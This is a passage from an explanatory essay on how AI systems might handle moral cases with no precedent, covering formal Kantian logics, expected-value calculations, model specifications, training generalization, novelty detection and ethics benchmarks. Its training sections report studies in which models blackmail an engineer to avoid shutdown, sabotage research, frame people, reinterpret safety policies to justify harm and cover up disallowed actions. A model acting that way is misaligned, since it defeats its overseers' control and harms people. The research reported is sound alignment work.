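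- System: if the patient has given informed consent to notification and has not taken the medicine, notify.
- Patient, plan 1: if I have taken the medicine and want to go on the outing, go.
- Patient, plan 2: if I have not consented, have not taken the medicine and want to go on the outing, go.

The system's rule can't conflict with plan 1, because the patient either took the medicine or didn't. It can't conflict with plan 2 either, because the patient either consented or didn't. Plan 2 has to include the lack of consent, since a patient who has knowingly agreed to lose the outing can't coherently plan to go anyway. If the system notified without asking for consent, its rule would conflict with plan 2 and be unethical whenever a patient had such a plan.

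For the consent to be real, staff should discuss the consequences with the patient, not just hand over paperwork, and the patient must have realistic alternatives to agreeing. A resident with nowhere else to live has arguably not consented freely. Consent also has to come before the decision and cover the risk in question. The triage patient may be too ill to consent, and an earlier agreement to "standard treatment" would hardly cover a drug combination that nobody has studied.

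### A universalization test in formal logic

Hooker and Kim leave it to human programmers to apply their principles. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* presents Taylor Olson's logic FULL, which specifies one test precisely enough for formal proofs. The test applies to maxims, which are an agent's own rules of action. In FULL, a maxim always has the form "I will do this action for this purpose". It leaves out circumstances because an agent could otherwise tailor the circumstances until the maxim passed.

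Kant's principle permits acting only on maxims that one could will as a universal law without contradiction. Philosophers disagree about what kind of contradiction Kant meant. On one reading, a maxim fails if the action would become inconceivable once everyone acted on the maxim, as promising would if everyone broke their promises. Murder is hard to rule out on this reading, because it would remain conceivable however many people committed it. FULL uses the reading that Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard defend, on which a maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone with that purpose acted the same way.

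The universalization test has three steps:

1. The agent wills a world in which everyone with the purpose acts as the maxim describes.
2. The agent also wills to act on the maxim in that world.
3. The system checks whether these two commitments lead to a contradiction.

In symbols, a maxim M of agent a is permissible exactly when:

Γ, Wills(a, UL(M)) ∧ Wills(a, M) ⊬ ⊥

Γ is the set of facts the system has, UL(M) is the universal version of the maxim, and ⊬ ⊥ means that no contradiction follows.

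Olson's main example is Karli, who wants money to travel and considers promising to repay her friend Jan with no intention of doing so. To universalize the maxim, FULL replaces Karli with "everyone who wills to have travel money" and Jan with "someone". The universal law is therefore that everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to someone. The proof uses three background facts:

- B1: Someone other than Karli also wants travel money.
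- B2: Promising to repay brings in money only if the person who receives the promise believes it.
- B3: People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

It also uses three rules about willing. Anyone who wills something wills whatever follows from it. Nobody wills both a thing and its opposite. And anyone who acts for a purpose takes the action to be a cause of that purpose. The proof runs as follows:

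| Line | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Karli wills a world in which someone makes a false promise | Universal law and B1 |
| 2 | Karli wills that nobody believes promises to repay | Line 1 and B3 |
| 3 | Karli wills that promising to repay brings nobody travel money | Line 2 and B2 |
| 4 | Karli wills that her own false promise to Jan won't bring her the money | Line 3, since a false promise is a promise |
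| 5 | Karli does not will that it will bring her the money | Line 4, since nobody wills opposites |
| 6 | Karli wills that it will bring her the money | Her maxim, since she acts for that purpose |
| 7 | Contradiction, so the maxim is impermissible | Lines 5 and 6 |

None of the background facts is about right or wrong, so all the moral content comes from the test itself. A system with no decided cases about promises needs a test like this.

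B3 is the weak point because it implies that a single false promise anywhere would end all trust in promises. In reality, people lend money even though some borrowers cheat. B3 is so strong that the proof doesn't need the universal law, since Karli's own false promise would destroy everyone's belief in promises, including Jan's, and lead to the same contradiction. If the system's facts included one false promise by a stranger, it would also follow that no promise brings in money, and even an honest promise to repay would fail the test. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and that the words "all" and "some" can't express this, and plans to add terms such as "few" and "most". If B3 said that trust collapses when most borrowers lie, one false promise wouldn't end it, and the proof would need the universal law.

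In Olson's proof about murder, Karli considers killing a rival candidate to get and keep a job. This works only if nobody murders Karli, but somebody else wants the same job. If everyone with that purpose killed their rivals, somebody would kill Karli, so the maxim fails. The verdict depends on the purpose as well as the action. Cutting into a willing patient to save the patient's life passes, because surgery would still save lives if all surgeons did it.

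The remaining proof concerns a maxim of never helping anyone, for the sake of leisure. Everyone wants leisure, and nobody can stay alive without some help from others. If everyone who wanted leisure refused to help, Karli would get no help and would not be alive, yet she has to be alive to will anything. It follows in FULL that Karli must help someone at some point. Kantians call this an imperfect duty because it leaves open whom to help and when, so it does not settle whether a rescue robot must help the person in front of it. The formula is also odd because FULL derives an obligation by negating the forbidden action and leaving the purpose unchanged. Strictly speaking, then, Karli must help someone in order to have leisure.

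### When a fact is missing

Suppose the system lacks B3. It can still derive line 1, that someone makes a false promise, but nothing connects false promises with a loss of belief. No contradiction follows, so under FULL's definition Karli may cheat Jan. The false promise is permitted because the system lacks knowledge of how trust works, not because it has found a reason in favor of the promise. Murder becomes permissible in the same way if the system lacks the fact that being murdered would stop Karli from keeping the job.

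By default, FULL counts a maxim as impermissible if it cannot be proved permissible. This rule is not an effective safeguard, because the definition already treats a maxim as permissible if it produces no contradiction.

Prohibitions are more robust than permissions here. A prohibition is proved by deriving a contradiction from some facts, and the proof still holds when the system learns more, unless one of those facts turns out to be false. A single new fact can overturn a permission. A supervisor therefore only has to check the facts used in the proof before relying on a prohibition, but would have to know that nothing important was missing before relying on a permission.

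Designers would probably remember to include something like B3, since everyone knows that liars lose trust. A language model could also supply many such ordinary facts, and Sanwoolu (2025) argues that these models could form maxims that take account of morally relevant facts. The drug interaction is different because nobody has recorded it. Suppose the triage system's maxim is to give the drug to make the patient better. If the system knew that the combination would make this patient worse, the maxim would fail because the action would defeat its own purpose. Without that knowledge, the maxim passes, just as it would for a drug that doctors had used safely for decades.

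Hooker and Kim's principles also tend to permit more when the agent knows less. A plan satisfies the generalization principle if the agent can rationally believe that it would still work if everyone followed it. A programmer who had no idea how shops respond to theft might rationally believe this of the shopper's plan. Likewise, a plan violates autonomy only if the agent cannot rationally deny that it would interfere with someone. The formulas don't require the agent to look for missing facts before acting, though one could add that a rational agent must do so.

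An empty case base also leaves every option open, but the reason model classifies the outcome as free, so a supervisor can see that somebody still has to decide. "Permissible" suggests that the action has been examined and has passed. A designer could make undecided cases easier to see by having the system give one of three answers. It would call a maxim forbidden if a contradiction follows, permitted if it can prove that the action would still achieve its purpose when everyone did it, and undecided otherwise. Without B3, Karli's false promise would then be undecided. But proving that an action would still achieve its purpose takes a lot of information, so many harmless maxims would be undecided too.

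Limited time causes a related problem. No procedure can always confirm that statements using "all" and "some" don't lead to a contradiction. If a system searches for a few seconds and finds no contradiction, one may still exist, so an emergency system shouldn't treat an unfinished search as permission.

The universalization test is more useful for the other ethical question in the triage case, how plainly to tell the staff what the system doesn't know. Suppose the system considers hiding that nobody has studied the combination, so that the staff will accept its recommendation quickly. They accept recommendations quickly only because they trust the system to report such gaps. If every triage system hid them, staff would start checking everything, and hiding the gap would no longer get a quick acceptance. The maxim therefore fails the test, and showing this requires facts about hospital staff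 rather than the drug.

### Other formal versions

Thomas Powers had anticipated the need for background facts. His *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2011, first published in 2006) considers three ways a machine could apply Kant's principle. It could deduce verdicts directly from facts, use commonsense reasoning in which new information can overturn a conclusion, or treat ethical deliberation as similar to revising a set of beliefs. These proposals outline what a Kantian machine would require but not how to implement it. *Deontological Machine Ethics* warns that a simple consistency test "may be vacuous", forbidding only maxims that obviously contradict themselves, even if designers add "buttressing" rules. In Olson's proofs, FULL's background facts serve as the buttressing rules, and the false-promise case shows what happens when one is missing.

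In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) built a working version in Isabelle, proof-assistant software that checks every step of a proof. It adds Kant's principle as an axiom to an existing logic of obligation, in about 100 lines of code. Each of Singh's maxims has a circumstance, an action and a goal, such as being short of money, falsely promising to repay a loan, and getting quick cash. While writing the code, Singh found that the axiom leads to inconsistency unless it excludes maxims whose circumstances already contain the action and goal, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast".

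The system proves that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible. It needs definitions of both and a fact that Singh calls the convention of trust: if everyone utters a particular falsehood, nobody will believe it. A lie has to be believed to achieve its goal and a joke doesn't, so only the lie fails when everyone tells it. This version of the fact is more realistic than B3 because trust collapses only when everyone lies. Singh also tested the system for eight properties that a Kantian theory should have, such as never producing contradictory obligations. It had all eight, while an earlier formalization by Moshe Kroy had two and the logic without Kant's principle had none. This result is less impressive than it sounds because Singh checked the code against the tests while writing it.

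Singh's most ambitious example is the old problem for Kantians of whether someone may lie to protect a victim when the murderer comes to the door and asks where the victim is. Korsgaard argues that this lie is permissible because the murderer is also being deceptive, by hiding the purpose of the question. Singh gave the system several assumptions from Korsgaard's argument, including that people don't believe statements they think are lies, and the system proved that the lie is permissible. But according to a comment beside the proof, the assumptions were too weak to generate a prohibition and the proof didn't use them, so the system reached Korsgaard's conclusion without using her argument. Isabelle can verify that a permission follows from the axioms, but not that the user has supplied enough facts for a prohibition to emerge.

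Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, used the same proof assistant to check a different argument, by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. Kant's principle tests one maxim at a time. Gewirth instead tried to derive a universal right from what every agent must accept in order to act at all:

1. I act for a purpose that I have freely chosen.
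2. I therefore regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose.
4. I must therefore regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. I therefore have a right to them, which means that others ought not to interfere with them.
6. The same reasoning applies to every agent who acts for purposes, so every such agent has this right.

An ordinary laptop can verify the whole proof in under a second. However, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to supply premises that Gewirth's original argument didn't include. One defines interference, and another amends Kant's rule that "ought" implies "can" so that if something ought to happen, it also ought to be possible. The most important premise links goodness to obligation. If I necessarily regard something as good, and it is possible, then it ought to come about.

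In the formal version, that obligation doesn't belong to anyone in particular, which allows the argument to move from my need for freedom to other people's duty not to interfere with it. A sceptic can agree that I need freedom, and even that I have every reason to pursue it, but deny that my need gives anyone else a duty. The computer proof makes this disagreement easier to locate but can't resolve it.

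*Safety without alignment* (2023) proposes constraining advanced AI with Gewirth's principle, arguing that any agent capable of purposeful action and rational thought would contradict itself by denying it. It cites the computer proof as progress but says much of the proposal is still a research plan. Even with a perfect proof, a system would need more than this principle to handle many new cases. If two patients need the last free bed, both have a right to well-being, and the theorem doesn't rank their claims. For the drug interaction, the system would still need to know which option threatens the patient's well-being.

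### Calculating consequences instead

A system with no precedents could also start from consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. An essay published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that this is the most plausible basis for a machine ethic. Under utilitarianism, the best-known version, the system lists its options, estimates the probability and value of each possible outcome, and chooses the option with the highest expected value. It can compare any two options for which it has these estimates, however unfamiliar the situation.

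Singh objects that the method requires far more knowledge of the world than Kantian ethics does, because consequences continue indefinitely and assessing even one takes information about the world before and after the event. The firefighting robot that chose the insulin over the patient went wrong because it predicted a long blockade. But Kantian tests depend on predictions too. To reject the theft of the watch, somebody has to predict how shops would respond to a wave of thefts that has never happened, which may be harder than predicting the effects of one theft.

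Expected value at least gives a system a way to represent its ignorance. Suppose that giving the triage patient the drug is worth 10 if the combination is safe and −100 if it is dangerous, and that waiting for a pharmacist costs 5 because the patient gets worse. If p is the probability that the combination is dangerous, then:

- Expected value of giving the drug: 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p
- Expected value of waiting: −5

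Giving the drug is better if p is below about 14%. The system doesn't know p, since nobody has studied the combination, but unlike FULL it doesn't have to treat an unknown danger as no danger. If a dangerous interaction were worth −1,000, the threshold would fall to about 1.5%, and the calculation doesn't determine which value is right. Once somebody has chosen the values, the hospital only needs to know which side of the threshold the risk is on. A pharmacologist who knows how each drug works may be able to judge that without a study of the combination.

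## Training judgment that carries over to new cases

The expected-value calculation for the triage patient needed numbers for how bad a dangerous interaction would be and how much harm a delay would do. A system built on a language model can propose such numbers even when no earlier case applies, because its training text includes medical guidelines, court judgments, novels and many arguments about what people owe each other. How well it handles a new question depends on whether what it learned from old situations carries over, which researchers call generalization.

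Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, recall that until recently many people thought machine moral understanding would require programming a moral theory in symbols or learning values from people's choices. Instead, a fair degree of moral reasoning emerged when developers trained models on internet text and then on instructions and human feedback. Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment supports this, since models without moral labels sorted everyday claims much as people did.

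### Delphi and what followed

Delphi was the best-known early attempt to train moral judgment directly. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) took a language model that could already answer commonsense questions and trained it further on crowdsourced judgments from the Commonsense Norm Bank. A user typed in a situation and Delphi returned a short verdict. Its verdicts were that killing a bear is wrong, killing one to save a child is okay, and killing one to please a child is wrong.

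Delphi matched people's judgments on 92.8% of Norm Bank examples that were not in its training data. GPT-3, then a leading general-purpose model, matched them on 60.2%. Jiang and colleagues concluded that language models need explicit moral teaching.

The test examples came from the same collection as the training examples and described similar everyday situations. The score shows that Delphi could judge new combinations of familiar elements, much as MedEthEx did with its 14 remaining cases, though on a far larger scale. The score is weak evidence about situations that none of the contributors had imagined. A public demonstration with over four million queries was a rougher test. Jiang and colleagues admit that it exposed bias as well as surprisingly good answers, and they call Delphi's biases and inconsistencies "pervasive".

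Five years later, a separate moral model looks unnecessary for everyday cases because general-purpose models handle them well. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues in which people rated a language model's moral expertise about as highly as an expert ethicist's. Much of the research now concerns narrower failures. Irrelevant details can change a model's verdict, and models that can discuss social norms are far worse than people at recognizing them in first-person video.

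### Written guidance and its gaps

Developers now also write documents describing how they want a model to behave, and train the model on them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes in detail the values and behaviour the company intends for its model Claude, and takes precedence over the company's other guidance. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists mainly of direct instructions to the company's models, including a "chain of command" for reconciling conflicting instructions.

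*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to prepare a model for situations that such a document doesn't mention. One is to cultivate values and judgment that the model can apply in context, on the theory that if it understands why a rule exists, it can work out what to do in cases the rule doesn't cover. This approach, which the paper associates with Claude's constitution, would give the model the advantage that the ambulance driver had over the rule-based governor at the park gate. The other is to write clearer and more comprehensive rules, because values may be too vague to constrain behaviour in strange circumstances.

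OpenAI's document leans towards rules but doesn't rely on their wording alone. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every policy and instruction has a level of authority, and in a conflict the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of the higher one. If instructions leave details open, the model should fill them in while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to send appointment reminders, and nobody has told the model what to do when a patient dies. Sending the reminder would not serve the purpose of the instruction, so the model can hold it. Caution about side effects counts against deleting the patient's records, so the model can leave them alone.

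That case is easy because the purpose of the instruction and the caution about side effects are compatible. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for cases where principles conflict. They started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had displayed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that forced a choice between the two values in each pair. In one request, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. Doing the task as asked conflicts with serving the business.

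Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to the requests. Another model scored each response on two values, from 0 (extremely opposed) to 6 (extremely in favour). For each request, Zhang and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the 12 scores on each value and used the larger one as the level of disagreement. Most of the models diverged substantially on over 70,000 of the more than 300,000 scenarios.

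Some of that disagreement is unsurprising, because different companies want different behaviour. The five OpenAI models are more informative because one specification covers them all. Three language models judged whether their responses complied with it. By majority vote, the judges found a problem with all five responses in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, compared with 5.1% of scenarios on which the five disagreed strongly. If varied responses to a scenario all break the specification, it may be impossible to satisfy in that scenario. For example, when a user requests information that could be dangerous but also has legitimate research uses, refusing goes against the principle "assume best intentions" and answering goes against the safety principles.

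In other scenarios, the guidance was too loose. In one, all five models refused to explain how to build a firearm for self-defence from household items. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others didn't, but the judges rated all the responses equally compliant.

The judges often disagreed with each other as well, giving the same ruling between 67% and 77% of the time, depending on the pair. In one scenario, a homeschooling parent wants a science curriculum that leaves out evolution and climate change but still prepares the children for college. One judge accepted the resulting curriculum because everything in it was true. Another objected that leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. Both are reasonable readings of the requirement to be factual, and nothing in the specification settles which is correct.

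Zhang and colleagues designed these scenarios to be difficult, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. The models are also more than a year old. Even a more capable model can't obey two instructions that really contradict each other, though, and its developer may not have decided which one it should break.

### What carries over from training

A good document helps only if training on it changes what the model does in situations unlike the training examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this at Anthropic using fictional dilemmas in which a model works as an autonomous agent and can advance its goals by doing something seriously wrong. In one, it can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. In others, it can sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

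Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in tests that tempted them to. Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, without tools such as an email account. They suspect that in situations this training didn't cover, the models fell back on patterns from their original training text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

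Kutasov and colleagues then trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each misbehaved, averaged over the three kinds of dilemma. The amounts of training material are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Additional training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
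| Similar dilemmas, in which it also reasons about ethics | 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good conduct achieved little until they also included reasons for it. To produce these reasons, the researchers told the model that wrote the examples to think about matters such as honesty and transparency, then removed those instructions before training. The last row is the most relevant to novel cases, because in the advice conversations a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, while in the test the AI itself has to act.

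The researchers also ran automated audits for misbehaviour in a wider range of situations. Training on dilemmas similar to the test did not improve the results. The model trained on advice had the best overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

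Reasons alone don't explain why training on advice generalized better, because the 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas also contained reasons. The model trained on those dilemmas still did worse in the audits than the one trained on advice. The variety of the advice, or its distance from the test, probably helped too. The quality of the answers certainly helped. A model had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

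Training on other material also carried over to new cases. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail and the constitution does not directly mention the test scenarios. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary chat exercises also helped, even though the model never needed the tools.

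An experiment by Li and colleagues shows that the reasons a model learns for its preferences can strongly affect how it generalizes them. They trained one copy of a small model on documents that explained preferences such as cream cheese over Brie by a commitment to affordable things, and another copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a fondness for American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations expressing those preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

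The conversations about cheese were consistent with both values, so they couldn't determine how either copy would behave elsewhere. Case bases have the same problem, because a precedent recorded without its reason settles fewer new cases. But with a case base, people can see that a new case is unsettled, whereas a trained model generalizes in some direction anyway, and its developer may not find out which until the case comes up.

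Li and colleagues also tried the method on situations like Anthropic's, in which a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced. The documents explained how a model should think about its own survival and goals, and the fine-tuning used simple conversations. Misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. The test put the models in a new setting, but the documents had already covered its moral subject, self-preservation, at length.

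One experiment compared the two approaches to unforeseen cases by expanding five rules into two versions of equal length, one with explanations of the values behind the rules and one with more detailed subrules. Both versions worked better than the bare rules. Explanations were better at preventing one failure, in which the model reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify doing harm. One model did this 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. This supports explaining rules, but it isn't a reason for developers to stop writing detailed ones.

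Seven months after these two studies, Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported that Claude and other systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. This account is compatible with that of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that some training methods carry over much better than others and acknowledged that they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios their tests don't include.

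Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods to correct ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in long audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who each had up to eight hours. But each fault already had a definition and a public test. A developer can't use the same procedure on a moral mistake nobody has thought of yet.

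### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Training may not carry over to new cases, so a system needs a way to recognize when a case is unlike those it learned from, so that it can consider asking a person. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, point out that standard classifiers have no "I don't know" category. Developers often compensate by rejecting answers that score below a cutoff, but a model can give a high score to a wrong answer about something it has never seen.

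One alternative is to measure how far an input is from the training data. A program converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. It can then compare a new case x with every stored example xᵢ:

novelty(x) = 1 − maxᵢ cos(e(x), e(xᵢ))

Here e is the embedding and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. If the nearest example is far away, the novelty score is high and the system flags the case. For a large language model, almost any sentence resembles something in the training text, so a hospital would do better to compare new patients with the cases it used to test the system.

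Another method is to look for disagreement among answers. Zhang and colleagues draw on query by committee, an older technique in which several models answer the same question and widely varying answers indicate uncertainty. With only one model, a developer can reword a case several times and check whether the verdict stays the same.

Repeated changes in how a system classifies an object can be a warning that the input is unfamiliar, as they were in a fatal accident in 2018. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) describes how a self-driving vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle in the street. The vehicle's software apparently kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and some other object. It could not recognize a person and a bicycle as two separate things, and it did not account for people crossing outside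 a crosswalk. A system designed to slow down whenever its classifications kept changing might have avoided the collision.

These methods are much less useful when a case looks ordinary but is morally different. Suppose a woman asks a care home's AI assistant what time her mother's hospital appointment is. The assistant has answered many such questions from relatives, but this time the mother has told the staff that her daughter takes her money and must not know where she will be. The request is almost identical to the others, so its novelty score is low, and the assistant gives the appointment time however the request is reworded.

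Embeddings capture wording and subject matter better than moral importance. Zhu and Lazar counted two moral considerations as the same if their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.70. They warn that this threshold can match considerations that differ in detail and miss pairs that express the same concern, so they also had a language model read the full texts.

Agreement between models can be just as misleading, because they learn from much of the same text and often from similar feedback. In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, a user asks for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. All the OpenAI models refused. Zhang and colleagues argue that this broke the *Model Spec*'s principle that no topic is off limits, although the refusals seem to have followed from its requirement of factual accuracy. The guidance left the conflict between these two principles unresolved,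 and a detector based on disagreement between models would have missed it.

### Testing judgment without an answer key

People don't agree on what is right in the hardest new cases, so a test can't simply compare a model's answers with the right ones. *MoReBench* (2025) instead grades the reasoning behind the answers. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, some in which an AI advises a person and others in which it has to act. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about these dilemmas, and a second expert reviewed each set of criteria.

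Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3 if good reasoning should meet it, or from −1 to −3 if good reasoning should avoid it. A rubric for the triage patient might give 3 points for mentioning that nobody has studied the drug combination, and −3 for calling it safe. Another language model checks which criteria a response meets. A response that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 100, and a response that does the reverse scores 0.

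To check that the rubrics didn't favour one side, experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, which was not a statistically significant difference. This suggests the rubrics are fair, but it also shows that a philosopher can argue well in about 500 words and still miss much of the rubric. A middling score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is reasoning badly.

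Zhu and Lazar asked models to write a rubric for each dilemma, as the philosophers had done. In a sample of 100 dilemmas, the rubrics from three leading models captured between 84% and 89% of the content of the human rubrics. The same models had scored only 68 to 72 when they wrote ordinary responses. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the human rubrics did not meet the benchmark's own requirement of generality, and that rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

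The paper concludes that earlier work had underestimated how well models reason about morality. Its results do show that models can identify the relevant considerations in a dilemma, but they are less convincing on whether models can weigh them. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, captured 86% of the human rubrics, more than the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, but scored only 53.5 when it had to write a response. If a small model can list considerations as completely as a large one, completeness is a poor measure of the judgment needed to decide between them.

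The listing ability could still help when a request looks familiar. Before answering the daughter, the care home's assistant could list the facts that would make it wrong to tell her about the appointment. The list would probably include an objection from the mother, and the assistant could then check whether the staff had recorded one.

Grading written reasoning is also useful only to the extent that the reasoning reflects how the model reached its decision. *MoReBench* mainly grades the text that a model generates before its final response, and for many commercial models only a summary of this text is available. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An evaluator could therefore give high marks to an explanation that had little to do with the model's choice.

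Rewording tests avoid part of this problem because they measure what the model decides. The tester changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options, and checks whether the verdict stays the same. Shaw and colleagues, cited by Zhu and Lazar, found that irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. A model could pass such a test by giving the same answer to everything, so the tester should also change something that does matter. In the bear examples, for instance, the right answer changes when the purpose changes from saving a child to pleasing one.

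A model's training data may also include a published dilemma and discussions of it, so a good answer may be partly recall. *MoReBench* keeps half of its dilemmas private for this reason. A more direct solution is to use dilemmas written after training ended. Kutasov and colleagues chose models whose original training had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the published scenario could not have been in that training data.

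Dilemmas that test judgment without precedent should depend on something that didn't exist or that nobody had discussed when training ended, such as a newly invented medical procedure. A newly written dilemma about whether to tell a friend that their partner is cheating wouldn't qualify, because models would have read thousands like it. Testers will have few suitable dilemmas, and each becomes less useful once discussions of it enter the training data of later models.

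### Agreement with people and moral correctness

LaCroix objects to using survey data in place of moral facts, as many of these tests do, because most respondents could be wrong. Some of the researchers behind the Moral Machine study proposed using its nearly 40 million data points to automate self-driving cars' decisions in accidents by a kind of vote. LaCroix argues that a test based on this data measures how closely a machine matches average opinion. Delphi's 92.8% score is open to the same objection.

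LaCroix also thinks that such tests misuse moral dilemmas by treating them as exam questions with a correct answer. Philosophers invented the trolley problem to explore why it might be permissible to do something with a foreseeably terrible result. They compare cases, such as diverting a trolley towards one person and pushing a person into its path, to find out what makes the moral difference.

LaCroix and Luccioni go further and argue that nobody can build a benchmark for whether a system is ethical. Part of their argument concerns the nature of ethics, but they maintain that the project would fail even if they were wrong about that, because the ways a system can fail multiply very quickly as its range of actions grows, and a fixed set of questions can't represent them all.

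Defenders of these tests could reply that people's judgments are at least evidence about what is right. Jiang and colleagues appeal to Rawls's reflective equilibrium, but Delphi implements only the part that learns from common judgments, not the part that rejects them when they conflict with justice. *MoReBench* doesn't require a particular verdict, but experts' opinions still determine its criteria, and more than half of the experts came from the United States.

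Some tests can expose mistakes without a survey of people's opinions or an assumption about which verdict is correct. If a model recommends treating a patient when a form lists treatment first, but recommends against it when the same form lists treatment second, at least one of the recommendations is unjustified. This does rely on the assumption that the order of options on a form has no moral importance, but people who disagree about most other ethical questions can accept that.

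Consistency is only a minimum, because a model can be consistently wrong. A tester has to rely on somebody's values to call a consistent verdict a mistake. LaCroix and Luccioni recommend speaking of values instead of ethics, because this forces developers to specify which values they mean and whose they are. A hospital following their advice would report that a named group of clinicians and patients had agreed with its triage system in 90% of the cases they reviewed, rather than that the system was 90% ethical. Other patients could then object to the choice of group.

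## Deciding whether to act, wait or ask

A system can check its cases, derive what it can from principles and still have no verdict it should rely on. It then has to act anyway, wait, or ask a person. Anderson and Anderson would bar machines from deciding where ethicists have no consensus. They don't expect this to rule out much, because they think people agree more readily on how machines should treat people than on how people should treat each other. Hooker and Kim object that not choosing is itself a choice. They also point out that Anderson and Anderson want machine ethics to make progress on dilemmas that human ethicists can't resolve, and a machine that avoids those dilemmas won't make that progress.

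*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate replies to two critics of machine ethics. Anderson and Anderson restate their position there and recommend keeping humans in the loop when, for example, people disagree about the ethics. Ben Byford, who works on a machine ethics podcast, argues that in many fields people can't react fast enough. Passengers in a self-driving car are unlikely to stay alert, so it may be safer for the car never to hand them control at short notice.

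Much of this dispute is about how long the system can wait. If a care-home resident refuses a vitamin pill, the robot can leave the question for the nurse in the morning with little harm from the delay, but a car two seconds from a collision has no time to ask anyone.

### When asking is worth the delay

A simple rule compares what a question costs with what it is likely to prevent. The system should ask if:

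cost of delay < (chance of serious error if it acts now − chance after asking) × loss from the error

Suppose a serious error has a loss of 100, and asking a pharmacist about the triage patient would cut the chance of one from 10% to 2%. Asking would reduce the expected loss from error by 8, so it is worthwhile if the delay adds a loss of no more than 8. Waiting added a loss of 5 in the earlier calculation, so the system should ask. If the patient were getting worse so quickly that waiting added a loss of 12, the system should act on its best judgment.

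The rule needs an estimate of the whole delay. Suppose each five minutes of waiting counts as a loss of 2, and the pharmacist is always expected in another five minutes. A system that recalculated every five minutes would compare only the next loss of 2 with 8, and could wait all night. The hospital should therefore set a deadline in advance and decide what happens when it passes.

A more serious problem is that the probabilities are guesses. Nobody has studied the drug combination, so the 10% doesn't come from counting past patients. Suppose the real chance of a serious error could be anything from 1% to 30%, and that asking would remove four-fifths of it. Asking would then prevent an expected harm of between 0.8 and 24. If the harm from delay is 5, the system should act if the chance of error is 1% and ask if it is 30%.

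The guesses can also be wrong in a predictable direction, because a system that has missed the important feature of a case will tend to underestimate how much it needs help. The care home's assistant saw nothing unusual in the daughter's question about her mother's appointment. It would have put the chance of a serious error near zero, and under the rule it would have answered.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

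Ordinary machine learning improves by making mistakes and correcting them, which doesn't work if the first mistake is fatal. Some researchers have therefore looked for guarantees that don't depend on a good estimate of the risk in each case.

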